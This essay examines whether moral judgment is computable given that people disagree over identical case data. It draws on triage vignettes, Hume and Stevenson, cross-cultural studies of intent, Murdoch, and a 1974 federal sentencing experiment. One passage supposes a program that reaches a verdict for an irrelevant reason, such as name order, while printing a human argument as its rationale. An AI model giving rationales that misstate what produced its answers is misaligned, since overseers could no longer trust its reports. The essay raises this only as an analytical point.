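# Can moral decisions be computed if people judge the same data differently?

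## The argument from disagreement over the same data

A common argument that computer programs cannot make moral decisions starts from disagreement. People who know the same things about a case often judge it differently, while anyone who runs a program twice on the same input expects the same answer both times.

Two nurses on a night shift have one free intensive care bed, and they read the same file on two patients. A man of 78 will probably die before morning without the bed, and has perhaps one chance in four of surviving with it. A woman of 35 can survive on the ward until morning, but she will probably lose the use of her kidneys if she waits. With the bed, she would almost certainly recover fully. Anna thinks the man should go first, because his life is at stake tonight. Ben thinks the woman should, because the bed will do her more good. Both accept every figure in the file. They have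 reached different verdicts from the same case data. A verdict is one person's moral conclusion about a case, and case data is everything that a judge or a program learns about the situation.

Real hospital staff differ in much the same way as the fictional Anna and Ben. In *Determinants in Canadian health care workers of the decision to withdraw life support*, Cook, Guyatt and colleagues (1995) asked respondents to choose a level of care for the patient in each of 12 scenarios. More than half chose the same option in only one scenario. In eight, more than 10% of respondents chose opposite extremes of care. A companion study of intensive care doctors and bedside nurses, *Confidence in life-support decisions in the intensive care unit*, describes those extremes as comfort measures only and full aggressive care. The lack of a majority may partly be due to the number of options, since answers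 spread out more easily over several choices than over two, but that does not explain why sizeable groups chose opposite extremes.

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. People with the same case data sometimes reach different verdicts.
2. A program returns one output for one input.
3. So no program that runs on the case data can reproduce people's moral decisions.

The hospital surveys support the first premise. The second is close to a definition, and a similar idea appears in Kant, who expected all rational actors to reach the same conclusion, according to an essay on whether ethics is computable from the technology publisher O'Reilly. Ethics itself also demands sameness of output. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) points out that the main ethical theories all presuppose an agent whose commitments do not vary arbitrarily between equivalent situations. If Anna put the man first on Monday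 and the woman first on Tuesday, on identical files, she would owe an explanation. But this demand applies only to the consistency of Anna's own decisions and does not oblige her to agree with Ben.

### What the facts leave open

The premises do not explain why a complete set of facts should fail to settle the matter. David Hume gave the classic explanation in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he compares moral deliberation with geometry. Someone studying a triangle infers an unknown relation between its parts from the known ones. Someone judging a killing must have all the facts beforehand, and must withhold judgment if it is unclear who attacked whom. Once every circumstance is known, "the understanding has no farther room to operate". Hume attributes the approval or blame that follows to the heart.

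He supports this with examples. Ingratitude consists of one person's good will and kind acts and the other's ill will or indifference. None of these is itself the crime. The contrast between them isn't the crime either, because the same contrast exists when someone returns good for ill, and people praise that. A young tree that outgrows and kills its parent stands in the same relation to it as Nero did to the mother he murdered, but nobody blames the tree.

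Hume's gap between the facts and the verdict gives the argument only half of what it needs, because he does not claim that people fill the gap differently. He thought that human nature makes us disapprove of barbarity and treachery, whether we like it or not. Nero knew all the facts and felt no remorse, which Hume attributed to flattery and long practice in crime rather than to a rival moral view. The gap also does not rule out computation. Hume denies that reason can deduce blame from the facts, but a program does not have to deduce blame to predict it. Hume himself proposes collecting the actions that people approve of and looking for what they have in common, which is similar to fitting a statistical model to verdicts.

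The other half comes from the American philosopher Charles Stevenson, who separates disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude in an essay written in 1941 and collected in *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963). Two doctors who differ about the cause of an illness disagree in belief, since they cannot both be right, while two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants disagree in attitude, since they cannot both have what they want. Moral disputes usually involve both kinds. When a union and a company argue over whether wages should rise, they may differ about living costs and profits, and they also differ in what they favour. Stevenson gives attitudes the main role in such disputes for two reasons. They determine which facts are relevant (the wage level of fifty years ago is not, since it would change neither side's attitude), and the argument normally ends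 when the attitudes agree, even if some beliefs still differ.

Stevenson argues that it is therefore logically possible for two people to share every belief, make no error of reasoning, overlook no relevant evidence and still disagree, because of temperament, early training or social position. He declined to say whether this ever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale apparently denied him tenure because of his conclusion that such disagreement is possible.

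In this report, a fundamental moral disagreement is one that would remain if the parties agreed on all the non-moral facts and reasoned without error. Philosophers still argue over how often this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a similar concept, "radical" disagreement, and lists the ways in which moral realists, who believe in objective moral truths, try to explain away apparent examples. The parties may differ over some non-moral fact, self-interest or prejudice may distort their views, or they may not have reflected enough. According to the entry, any confident estimate of how much radical disagreement exists is premature, since philosophers have not settled what counts as such a shortcoming.

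Anna and Ben have the same file, but Stevenson's case requires them to have the same beliefs. Anna may have seen several patients with odds like the man's survive, and Ben may know how slowly beds free up in the morning. People given identical case data can still disagree about the facts, so giving everyone in an experiment the same page is not enough to isolate a difference in values.

Limited reasoning can also divide people who share their values. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, model a moral situation as a network of affected parties. Breadth is the number of parties and connections that an agent represents separately; depth is the number of steps, H, for which the agent follows the consequences. The agent scores an action by adding up the welfare U at each step t from 0 to H, with later steps discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

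score = U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + … + γᴴUᴴ

Suppose, for illustration, that both nurses use γ = 0.9 and agree that giving the man the bed is worth 10 at once and nothing afterwards, while giving it to the woman is worth 4 at once and 4 at each of the next two steps. A nurse who looks one step ahead scores the woman at 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 and chooses the man. A nurse who looks two steps ahead scores her at 10.84 and chooses her. The nurses disagree because they run the same procedure on the same data to different depths. Kanwal and colleagues present a formal model but do not measure how often real disputes work this way. They also assume that both agents are approximating a fixed moral objective, which Stevenson's disputants may lack.

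### From the case alone to the case and the person

A mathematical function pairs each input with exactly one output. It is computable if some step-by-step procedure always finishes with the right output. Long division is such a procedure for dividing whole numbers. The procedure only has to exist, even if nobody has found it or it is too slow to use. It also does not have to be short or intelligible, so computability is a weaker requirement than codifiability, which requires that someone could write morality down as a finite set of usable principles.

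Let x be the nurses' file. A function of the case data alone, f(data), would have to return "the man" for x to match Anna's judgment and "the woman" for x to match Ben's. No function can do both, because a function has only one value for each input. The argument is right so far, but the same is true of uncomputable functions, so the obstacle has nothing to do with computers.

But the function can take the person as an input along with the file. Then f(x, Anna) is "the man" and f(x, Ben) is "the woman", so each input has one output, as the second premise requires. If Anna would answer differently at the end of a long shift, the occasion can be an input too. Alternatively, the program can keep the file as its only input and return probabilities, say 0.5 for each patient. The pair of probabilities is still one output for one input.

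Some evidence suggests that knowing who is deciding helps predict a decision beyond what the case file shows. In *Physician Characteristics Associated with Decisions to Withdraw Life Support*, Christakis and Asch (1995) gave physicians four vignettes of comatose patients. In each, withdrawing life support matched the patient's earlier goals and the family's current wishes. Catholic and Jewish physicians were less willing to withdraw it. Younger physicians, specialists and those with more intensive care contact reported withdrawing life support more often in their own practice. Christakis and Asch conclude that these decisions do not depend only on clinical circumstances and patients' preferences. The vignettes are the better evidence for this, because physicians who report on their own practice have treated different patients. Even so, an association across a group falls far short of predicting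 what a particular doctor will decide.

A defender of the argument can reply that adding the person as an input changes the question, because Anna was asking who should get the bed, not what Anna would say. The reply has force, but it does not rescue the conclusion. *Significance of Disagreement*, a chapter for a handbook of metaethics, contrasts invariantism, on which the conditions for a successful moral judgment are the same for every judge, with variantism, on which they differ between judges. If the conditions are the same for everyone, Anna and Ben cannot both be right that their own patient must go first. Their disagreement then does not show that the right verdict is uncomputable, just as two pupils getting different totals does not show that addition is uncomputable. If the conditions vary, the person judging belongs among the inputs. The argument works only if we assume, without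 being given a reason, both that neither nurse is mistaken and that the nurse cannot be an input.

### Why a finite table is always computable

Disagreement cannot show that anything is uncomputable in the strict sense of the word. Suppose 50 nurses each judge 100 files, and their 5,000 verdicts are stored in a table. Given a file and a nurse, a program can look up the verdict, so it always finishes and is always correct. This works whether or not the nurses agree, and even if they tossed coins. A correct table also exists for every file of up to a thousand pages and every person who will ever live, because both numbers are finite, although nobody could compile it. Proofs of undecidability, which show that no procedure answers every question of some kind, concern infinite sets of inputs.

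The table makes the decisions computable only in a trivial sense, since it is of no help until someone has filled it in. To be useful in practice, a program must learn the function from some of the rows well enough to supply the missing ones. But many functions fit any given set of rows. If the patient in greater danger was also the younger one in every past file, then Anna's record fits a rule of favouring the patient in greater danger and a rule of favouring the younger patient equally well. The man of 78 is the first patient for whom the two rules give different answers.

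The other open question is whether the program's predictions of Anna's decisions give Ben any reason to act on them. Even if the program predicts Anna perfectly, Ben can accept every prediction and still see no reason to give the man the bed. Stevenson's point applies here too, in a form that the lookup table does not address. Ben and Anna can agree in belief about what Anna would decide and still disagree in attitude.

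### Four meanings of "reduce to computation"

Much of the dispute comes from the word "reduce", which can stand for four different achievements.

The most modest goal is to predict one person's verdict. This requires an individual model, which takes both the case data and the person as input. It is tested on whether it correctly predicts that person's verdicts on cases that weren't used to build it. The premises give no reason to think this is impossible, but the model may still fail if people's verdicts are too erratic or too few to learn from.

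Another achievement is reproducing the spread of verdicts, the share of people who reach each conclusion. If 55 of 100 nurses would choose the man, a program that outputs only "the man" matches the majority but leaves out the other 45. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) argues for retaining disagreement instead of treating one aggregate label as a community's whole view. A program can predict the 55–45 split exactly without being able to predict which nurses would choose the man. Perfect individual models of all 100 nurses would also give the spread.

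But there is one bed, and neither of these achievements assigns it. That takes a single decision, and preferably one that is defensible to the people who disagree with it. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, explains why this is harder than it looks. If Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, their opinions are evidence about a fact. If Carla wants to ski and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact to find and they need a compromise. With a moral disagreement it is not obvious which treatment fits, and Robinson distinguishes three:

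- A moral solution applies a theory or principle, such as "save the most years of life", and largely ignores who believes what.
- A compromise solution feeds the conflicting views into an aggregation rule, a method for turning many verdicts or preferences into one decision. Voting is the familiar example.
- An epistemic solution treats the views as evidence of the moral truth and allows for error.

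The epistemic solution can be a short calculation. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a 0.5 probability of being right, and that passing over the man would be a wrong of size 100 if Anna is right, while passing over the woman would be a wrong of size 30 if Ben is. Choosing the woman then has an expected wrong of 50 and choosing the man has one of 15, so the man gets the bed. A program could run any of the three solutions. But Ben may reject the method, or the 100 and the 30, as firmly as he rejected Anna's verdict, and Robinson grants that none of the compromise solutions she considers can guarantee everyone's acceptance. Political philosophers who write about "public reason" instead ask for principles that everyone could reasonably accept. That standard does not depend on Ben's actual consent, though people can also disagree about what is reasonable.

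The most demanding achievement is deciding for the right reasons. Robinson raises it with a system that predicts how a vote or a weighing of evidence would turn out, without carrying out either. Its decisions might match those of the real process every time, and one could still object that they do not rest on the right grounds. Predictions and decisions already differ in large language models, the systems trained on large amounts of text that run chatbots. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) finds that these models predict people will act out of loyalty, but their own decisions follow the fairness norms they endorse as right. A decision can follow an endorsed norm without being made for the right reason, so *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the rationales that people and models give as well as their verdicts. Even a stated rationale may not be what produced the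 answer. For example, a program could reach the same verdict as Anna by giving the bed to the man because his name came first in the file, and still print her argument as its rationale.

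## The same stories judged in ten societies

Anna and Ben may have brought different beliefs to the same file, and experiments that compare whole societies have the same problem. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (2016), Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues presented the same short stories of wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba of Namibia and the villagers of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

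The researchers tested whether people everywhere consider someone's reasons when judging what he did. Their stories covered four kinds of wrong: hitting someone, poisoning a village's water, stealing a bag and eating forbidden food. In one version the man acts on purpose, and in another he does it by accident, for example by mistaking someone else's bag for his own. Other versions don't state his intention but give him a motive (the bag holds expensive things) or a reason to hold back (it holds nothing of value). Both contrasts had similar effects, so the researchers pooled them as "high" and "low" intent.

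Each participant heard four stories, one of each version. After each story, they rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what other people would think of him. They also answered three questions that were used to check what they thought had happened: whether the man meant to do it, how the victim fared and how the victim felt.

Across all ten societies, high intent multiplied the odds of a rating one point more severe by about five, enough to raise a probability of 17% to 50%. The factor was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. It also varied by society. Barrett and colleagues estimate that it would be about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average and about 8 in a society one standard deviation above. Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and it had no significant overall effect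 among the Himba or on Yasawa.

In a second set of stories, a man hits someone and has a possible excuse. Every society judged him less harshly if he was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. Insanity, or a mistaken belief that he was breaking up a real fight, largely excused him in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not at all on Yasawa. No society judged him less harshly for sincerely believing that it was praiseworthy to hit a weak person to toughen him up.

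People within a society also differed from one another. In the first set of stories, the estimated variance in overall harshness was 1.05 between societies and 0.81 between individuals. In the second set, it was 0.37 between societies and 1.6 between individuals. Differences in how societies treated particular excuses added only 0.73. Some of the individual variance may come from how people use a rating scale, since some avoid the ends. Even so, a program given only a judge's society would miss much of the difference between judges.

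### Whether the listeners judged the same act

These results support the premise that people with the same case data reach different verdicts. It is harder to tell whether the listeners also agreed on the facts. The team translated the stories into nine languages and then back again to check the wording, but listeners can still imagine different situations from a faithful translation.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2016) pressed this objection soon after publication, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*. He doubts that notions such as "bad person" or "punishment" are similar enough across cultures for anyone to compare the ratings as numbers. He also points out that the theft takes place among strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know each other. Earlier fieldwork had found that Yasawans think it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers.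 This matters because the effect of intent varied most between societies in the theft story. Sperber also suggests that Yasawans may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale each time. That cannot explain all their answers, since they judged the man less harshly when he hit someone in self-defence or to reach the bucket.

Barrett replied that the team had tried to make the stories as comparable as possible, but conceded that "some, much, or all of the variance" might lie in how people interpreted them. He added that people might also have understood the act in the same way and disagreed about whether it was wrong. Thom Scott-Phillips, who joined the exchange, asked how the team could then be so confident that moral judgments themselves vary. His question is fair, because the experiment shows that answers differ but was not designed to separate differences in values from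 differences in how people understood the stories.

The poisoned well story shows how a background belief could change people's judgment of the same act. In the accidental version, a man puts insecticide in the local water because he believes it is safe. Barrett and Saxe (2021) suggest in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that people who depend on scarce water may regard putting any substance into a shared supply as inherently dangerous. They would then judge the man harshly even if they accept that he meant no harm, because he took a risk that nobody should take. Someone in Los Angeles, who gets water from a tap, may not think of the risk. Both listeners have heard that he made a mistake, but they differ over whether it was reasonable.

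Disagreements about what is reasonable are hard to classify as factual or moral. Whether it was reasonable to tip a strange powder into the neighbours' water depends partly on how often such powders are poisonous, which is a factual question, and partly on how much care a person owes the neighbours first, which is not. Barrett and Saxe note that even people from the same population, given the same information, disagree over whether a toymaker should have known that paint might contain lead. American courts have also reached opposite conclusions about whether it is negligent to omit a precaution that few people take but that would have prevented an accident.

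Barrett and Saxe also argue against using the 2016 results to divide societies into those that care about intentions and those that don't. In the original analysis, the effect of intent varied about as much between types of wrong as between societies, and the interaction between the two accounted for about twice as much variance as either. Americans, too, ignore intentions when they judge speeding. So knowing whether people are Yasawan or American is a poor substitute for knowing how they understand a particular kind of act.

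In Madagascar, a belief about consequences can make intention irrelevant to one kind of wrong. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe how Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related, so ignorance does not excuse them. For other wrongs, such as breaking a neighbour's bucket, the same people distinguish accidents from deliberate harm. Someone who shared the belief about catastrophe might well judge incest the same way.

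The stories also leave out information about the listener's relation to the act. In a related project, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler and colleagues (2015) found that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. Listeners have to fill in much of this when a story is set in "a village".

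### Looking for disagreement that facts cannot explain

The American philosopher Richard Brandt had tried to deal with this problem sixty years earlier. For *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he interviewed Hopi people in Arizona about their moral views and looked for a disagreement with white Americans that he could not trace to a difference in factual belief. In his best-known example, Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and the adults did not object. Many white Americans would have called this cruel.

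Brandt then looked for a belief among the Hopi that would explain the difference, such as that birds feel no pain or that animals receive some compensation after death. He found neither belief, and the Hopi he spoke to seemed to regard animals as closer to human beings than most white Americans did. He concluded that this was probably a basic difference in attitude. Stevenson had called such disputes logically possible but had not said whether they ever happen.

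Brandt's interviews let him ask about a hidden belief when he suspected one, which standardised stories do not allow. But he could only rule out explanations that occurred to him. The Hopi and the white Americans also did not judge the same fixed set of stories, so his comparison rests on his own sense of what white Americans thought.

Philosophers care about such cases because they might bear on moral truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus argued that nothing is good or bad by nature, since one person thinks good what another thinks bad. John Doris and Alexandra Plakias make a more careful version of this argument in *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008). Many moral realists expect that people who knew the relevant facts and reasoned well would eventually agree on moral questions. If some disagreements would remain even then,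 this kind of realism is hard to defend. Doris and Plakias therefore look for real disputes that can't be explained in the usual ways, such as by ignorance, bias or faulty reasoning.

Besides Brandt's study, they draw on research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen into honour and violence in the United States. In one experiment, employers around the country received a letter from a job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight. The man had boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North. When the applicant admitted stealing cars instead, the replies showed no such regional difference, so southerners were not simply more forgiving of criminals.

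All the employers had the same letter, and nothing suggests that southerners reasoned worse. Doris and Plakias tentatively think that such a dispute might be fundamental. But the employers could still disagree about the facts. A southern employer may believe that a man who ignores a public insult invites further attacks, while a northern employer may believe that the man can safely walk away, and each could be right about his own town.

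The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams makes a more general objection in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997). To show that two groups disagree fundamentally, a researcher must show that they are judging the same thing, and she doubts that anyone has done this across cultures. A stock example is a people who kill their ageing parents because they believe that everyone enters the afterlife in the body they had at death. An outsider sees this as murder and the children see it as a last service to their parents, but both might agree that children should look after their parents. Moody-Adams thinks that Brandt did not show that playing with a captive bird meant the same thing to the Hopi as to their critics.

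Her objection is strong against any particular study, but without a limit it would rule out all disagreement, because no two people attach exactly the same meaning to anything. Anna and Ben would not disagree, and neither would two neighbours arguing about abortion. Nor could anyone show that two cultures agree about anything. A difference in meaning should therefore count only if we can say what it is and explain why removing it would change someone's verdict, as we can with the belief about the afterlife.

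Another way to explain away these disputes is to claim that the parties share moral values but apply them differently. C. D. Meyers defended this view in 2013, and *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, criticises its use as a defence of realism. The claim is easy to make if the shared values are vague enough. Employers in both regions may value "respect", but sharing that value does not settle whether to hire a man who killed over an insult.

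### Seeing the same conduct differently

Differences in meaning can also arise within one person. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch describes such a case in her essay *The Idea of Perfection* (in *The Sovereignty of Good*, 1970). A mother thinks that her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law good-hearted but unpolished and undignified, too familiar, sometimes rude and tiresomely childish. She hides her opinion and behaves perfectly towards the young woman. In time the mother suspects that she herself is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. She comes to see her daughter-in-law as refreshingly simple, spontaneous, and youthful rather than childish.

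Murdoch adds that the daughter-in-law may have emigrated or died in the meantime, so that the mother has no new behaviour to observe. A recording of everything the young woman ever said would be the same before and after the mother changed her verdict. The same person has therefore judged the same data differently.

Hume would say that the mother had all the facts from the start and that her feelings then changed. Murdoch thinks this leaves out the mother's effort to see the young woman fairly. For Murdoch, "undignified" and "spontaneous" are attempts to describe the person accurately, and one may do it better than the other. The moral effort lies in choosing the description, before anyone asks what verdict follows.

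This is a practical problem for a program because someone has to write its input. If a file describes the young woman as "noisy and overfamiliar", it already contains much of the mother's first verdict. The writer could avoid such words and record only sounds and movements, but the program would then have to work out whether a remark was rude or playful. The well story has the same problem. A file could truthfully say that the man "made an honest mistake about a powder" or that he "put something he hadn't tested into everyone's water".

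Murdoch's example shows that a person can reconsider the same evidence and judge it differently, but it does not show how to tell which judgment is more accurate. Murdoch allows that the mother might be fooling herself because she wants to believe that her son is happy. From outside, a change of view that comes from love looks much the same as one that comes from wishful thinking.

### Sharing values but reasoning within limits

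Kanwal and colleagues explain disagreement by how people divide the limited effort they must split between breadth, the number of parties and links they represent, and depth, the number of steps they look ahead. People in their model share one standard of value, and the explanation doesn't rely on different ways of seeing either.

Greater breadth leaves less room for depth because each extra step has to cover every party and link. In a simple version of the model's formula, the effort required is b × (1 + H), where b is the number of parties and links represented (breadth) and H is the number of steps looked ahead (depth). With a limit of 33, someone who represents 11 parties and links can look two steps ahead. To look ten steps ahead within the same limit, the person would have to reduce the breadth to 3.

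Kanwal and colleagues work through an example of moderating an online network with two extremists, two moderates and one "connector" through whom extreme views reach the moderates. With six links between the five users, the network's full breadth is 11. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which spreads. The scores below measure welfare, so the number closer to zero is better.

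| Steps traced | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

Two moderators who want the same outcome and know how the network behaves choose differently when one looks further ahead. The one who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector, since this quickly cuts the moderates off from the extremists. The other looks ten steps ahead and leaves the connector alone, because the connector's resentment would eventually reach everyone.

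Too little breadth can cause the same mistake. A moderator might treat the extremists and the connector as one group of troublemakers. In the model, a moderator must treat everyone in a group the same way, so this one cannot sanction the extremists without also sanctioning the connector. Looking further ahead does not help, because the best option is no longer available.

The shorter-sighted moderator's choice, which loses about 0.32 compared with the best choice, counts as a mistake only under the model's assumption that there is one correct measure of welfare. If one moderator cared mainly about peace in the network and another about free expression, they could not use the same table to settle who was right.

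Kanwal and colleagues cite experiments in which adults under mental load judge more by outcomes and less by intentions, as young children do. The evidence from the stories counts against the idea that listeners in the ten societies who ignored the man's intention were reasoning less deeply. Yasawans took account of self-defence and necessity, which also requires attention to why someone acted. The Malagasy trace the consequences of incest a long way, and they treat intention as irrelevant for that reason. Americans who disregard a speeding driver's intentions do not lack mental capacity. Limited reasoning may well explain some disputes, but a researcher would have to measure it rather than infer it from an unfamiliar verdict.

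### Running different computations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, takes the comparison with calculation further and holds that morality itself is a computation. He means that when we ask what we should do, we are asking for the output of an idealised procedure that our brains carry out imperfectly, not that people consciously do sums. This would explain why people can discover just by thinking that something they had accepted is wrong, much as they can work out 19 × 103 without counting 1,957 objects.

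It also gives a meaning to moral error. Suppose one calculator shows 1957 for that sum and another shows 1959. Both obey the laws of physics, but we call the second wrong because we took it to be multiplying 19 by 103, and 1959 is not the answer. In the same way, Ben is wrong by his own standard if tiredness or a slip in reasoning leads him to a verdict that his idealised procedure would not give.

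When Anna and Ben disagree, one of them may have made an error in reasoning or be mistaken about the patients. They may also be answering different questions, because each is running a different procedure and calling it "morality". If one calculator works out 19 × 103 and another works out 19 × 101, their answers of 1957 and 1919 are both correct. Yudkowsky expects a good deal of overlap between people, since independent thinkers often reach the same moral conclusion, but describing morality as a computation doesn't guarantee that overlap.

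The main objection is that nothing determines which computation a person means. A brain's behavior is sometimes tired, hasty or inconsistent, and we have to decide which behavior belongs to the procedure and which is a fault in running it. For a calculator we can consult the designer or the manual, but people have neither. Their past verdicts do not determine the procedure either, because many procedures fit the same record, just as Anna's record fitted both a rule about danger and a rule about youth.

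Asking what Ben would think after full reflection does not clearly help. Suppose whichever argument he hears first makes him resistant to the other, so that he would settle firmly on the man if he first heard the case for urgency, and on the woman if he first heard the case for benefit. We could call either conclusion the true output of Ben's morality and the other an error. Anyone can check a multiplication independently by laying out 19 rows of 103 pebbles and counting them, but for a moral question we can only consult more people, who may share the same fault.

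The objection is weaker in easy cases. Almost any reasonable idealisation of almost anyone condemns torturing a child for fun, so the choice of idealisation hardly matters. The choice matters most in cases like the nurses', where small differences in the procedure change the answer. These are also the cases where people most want a computation to help.

### What to change when verdicts differ

Each explanation calls for a different response. For example, two listeners may agree that the man at the well made a mistake, but only one excuses him.

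If one of them has reasoned badly or stopped too soon, a program should aim for the verdict that better reasoning would produce, even if few people currently give it. Kanwal and colleagues draw this conclusion for artificial systems and warn that a program trained to imitate human judgments may also reproduce human limits.

If the listeners are picturing different situations, the story needs more detail. A researcher could add that the village has only one source of water, or that people there routinely test a new powder on a patch of ground first, and then see whether the verdicts converge. The mother in Murdoch's example already has all the evidence but lacks a fair description of it, which is harder to supply. A researcher could at least describe the same act to listeners in several ways to find out how much their verdicts depend on the wording.

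If the listeners are running different computations, both verdicts can be correct outputs, and forcing them to agree would misreport at least one. The program then needs the person as an input, because the standard it applies depends on who is judging.

It is hard to tell when this last response is the right one. If the verdicts converge once everyone knows about the water, the original disagreement was not fundamental. If they still differ, the disagreement may be fundamental, or the researcher may have missed the belief that matters, as Brandt could have done with the birds. No matter how many facts the researcher adds, a missed belief remains possible. This is a problem for a program meant to correct people, which has to treat some of their verdicts as mistakes, but not for one that only predicts what each listener will say, which requires the verdicts and not the reasons for them.

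## Fifty judges sentencing from the same files

The listeners in ten societies may have judged differently because they pictured different villages. That explanation is less plausible for federal judges in one region of the United States, who share a language, a legal training and a body of law. In 1974 the 43 active trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and seven semi-retired colleagues sentenced the same offenders on paper. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) compared their sentences.

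Over six weeks the judges received thirty presentence reports, in which probation officers describe an offender's crime, record and circumstances for the judge. Twenty came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and the organisers chose them to represent the courts' ordinary work. Each of the other ten came in two versions that differed in one respect, such as whether the offender had pleaded guilty. No judge received the file of a defendant he had sentenced in court.

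The offender in Case 1 was a union official over 40, convicted on nine counts of loan-sharking and tax offences. He had three earlier convictions and another serious charge pending. Forty-five judges returned sentences that could be ranked:

| Prison term | Number of judges |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 2 |
| 15 years | 11 |
| 12 years | 2 |
| 10 years | 15 |
| 7 to 9 years | 7 |
| 5 years | 7 |
| 3 years | 1 |

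Most of the judges added a fine, which in one case was $158,000. Thirteen judges gave the man at least 15 years and eight gave him five or less, so the wide range does not come from a few unusually harsh or lenient judges. Parole would have narrowed the gap in practice, because he could have applied for release after one year under the most lenient sentence and after six years and eight months under the most severe.

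Parole could not help when the judges disagreed about whether to send someone to prison at all, which they did in 16 of the 20 representative cases. For transporting stolen securities, one judge gave three years in prison and another gave a year's probation. In the remaining four cases, every judge chose prison. With the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case removed, the judges still split over prison in 12 of the 20.

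In a drug possession case, eight of the 49 judges who replied wanted more information before passing sentence. So the judges disagreed about whether the file was sufficient, as well as about what the sentence should be.

The experiment's obvious weakness is that the sentences were imaginary. Judges may have taken less care over them, and a few returned sentences that the law did not allow. Partridge and Eldridge tried to gauge the problem by looking only at judges with more than five years' experience and at eight kinds of crime that nearly all of them knew well. If carelessness had caused much of the disagreement, these judges should have disagreed less, but they disagreed about as much. The experiment probably also removed a source of disagreement found in real courts, where different probation officers describe similar offenders differently, much as the mother in Murdoch's example described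 her daughter-in-law in two ways.

Sentences varied far more among judges within each district than between districts, although judges in Brooklyn's district were somewhat harsher than average and those in the smaller districts somewhat milder. All ten Brooklyn judges had spent at least two years discussing each sentence with two colleagues before passing it, yet they still disagreed widely when they sentenced alone.

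### Why correcting each judge would not be enough

If judges differed only in how harsh they were, a program could correct for the difference. It would measure how much harsher or more lenient each judge usually was than the others, and adjust each new sentence by that amount.

To see whether this would work, Partridge and Eldridge ranked the sentences in 13 cases from 1, the harshest, to 50, the mildest. A judge who always fell in the middle would have an average rank of 25.5, and 29 of the 50 judges had averages within three places of that. But 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten mildest in another. One of them, Judge 33, had an average rank of 27 but gave the mildest sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. Moving all of this judge's sentences a place or two toward the harsh end would have made almost no difference. Only three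 of the 50 judges were consistently harsh or lenient.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much a fixed correction could achieve. Ranks from 1 to 50 have a variance of about 208, and the variance of the fifty judges' averages is about 36. Differences in overall harshness therefore account for, allowing for ties, between a sixth and a fifth of the variation in rank. This estimate is too high, because each average covers only 13 cases and some judges will have come out harsh by chance.

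Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein supply names for these differences in their book *Noise* (2021). By noise they mean unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, and they divide it into three kinds:

- Level noise is variation in overall harshness, which a fixed correction can remove.
- Pattern noise is variation in how judges respond to particular cases. One judge may be severe with tax evaders and mild with drug users, and another the reverse.
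- Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who might pass a different sentence on the same file after a bad night or a run of violent cases.

The proportions can vary between studies. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a 1981 survey in which 208 federal judges sentenced 16 hypothetical offenders. Level noise and pattern noise (which here includes occasion noise) each had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. Since the squares add, the total was √(2.4² + 2.4²), or about 3.4 years. A perfect correction for harshness would have removed half the variance in this survey, much more than in the Second Circuit. One reason may be that ranks exaggerate small differences. When most judges give an offender two or three years' probation, a few months can move a judge a long way down the list. But even in the later survey, the correction would only have reduced the spread from 3.4 years to 2.4.

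The last ten files give some idea of what causes the pattern noise. After sentencing a heroin dealer, 43 judges considered what they would have done if he had been an addict. Fifteen would have changed nothing, five would have reduced the sentence and one would have increased it. Twelve would have sent him for observation first. In another case, a doctor had been convicted of fraud or of handling stolen securities. Of 47 judges, 19 would have given him a lighter sentence if he had pleaded guilty, and 24 would not. Yet Partridge and Eldridge found that each fact accounted for only a small part of the disagreement, and they saw no sign that settling such questions would bring the sentences much closer together.

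None of this shows that the judges were erratic. As Partridge and Eldridge point out, each judge might have had a rational and consistent explanation for all 13 sentences, though these explanations would have to differ between judges. The study cannot confirm this, because each judge saw each file only once. A harsh sentence in the tax case could reflect a settled view of tax evasion or a bad mood that day. Only asking the same person the same question repeatedly can separate the two, as later research on kidney allocation has done.

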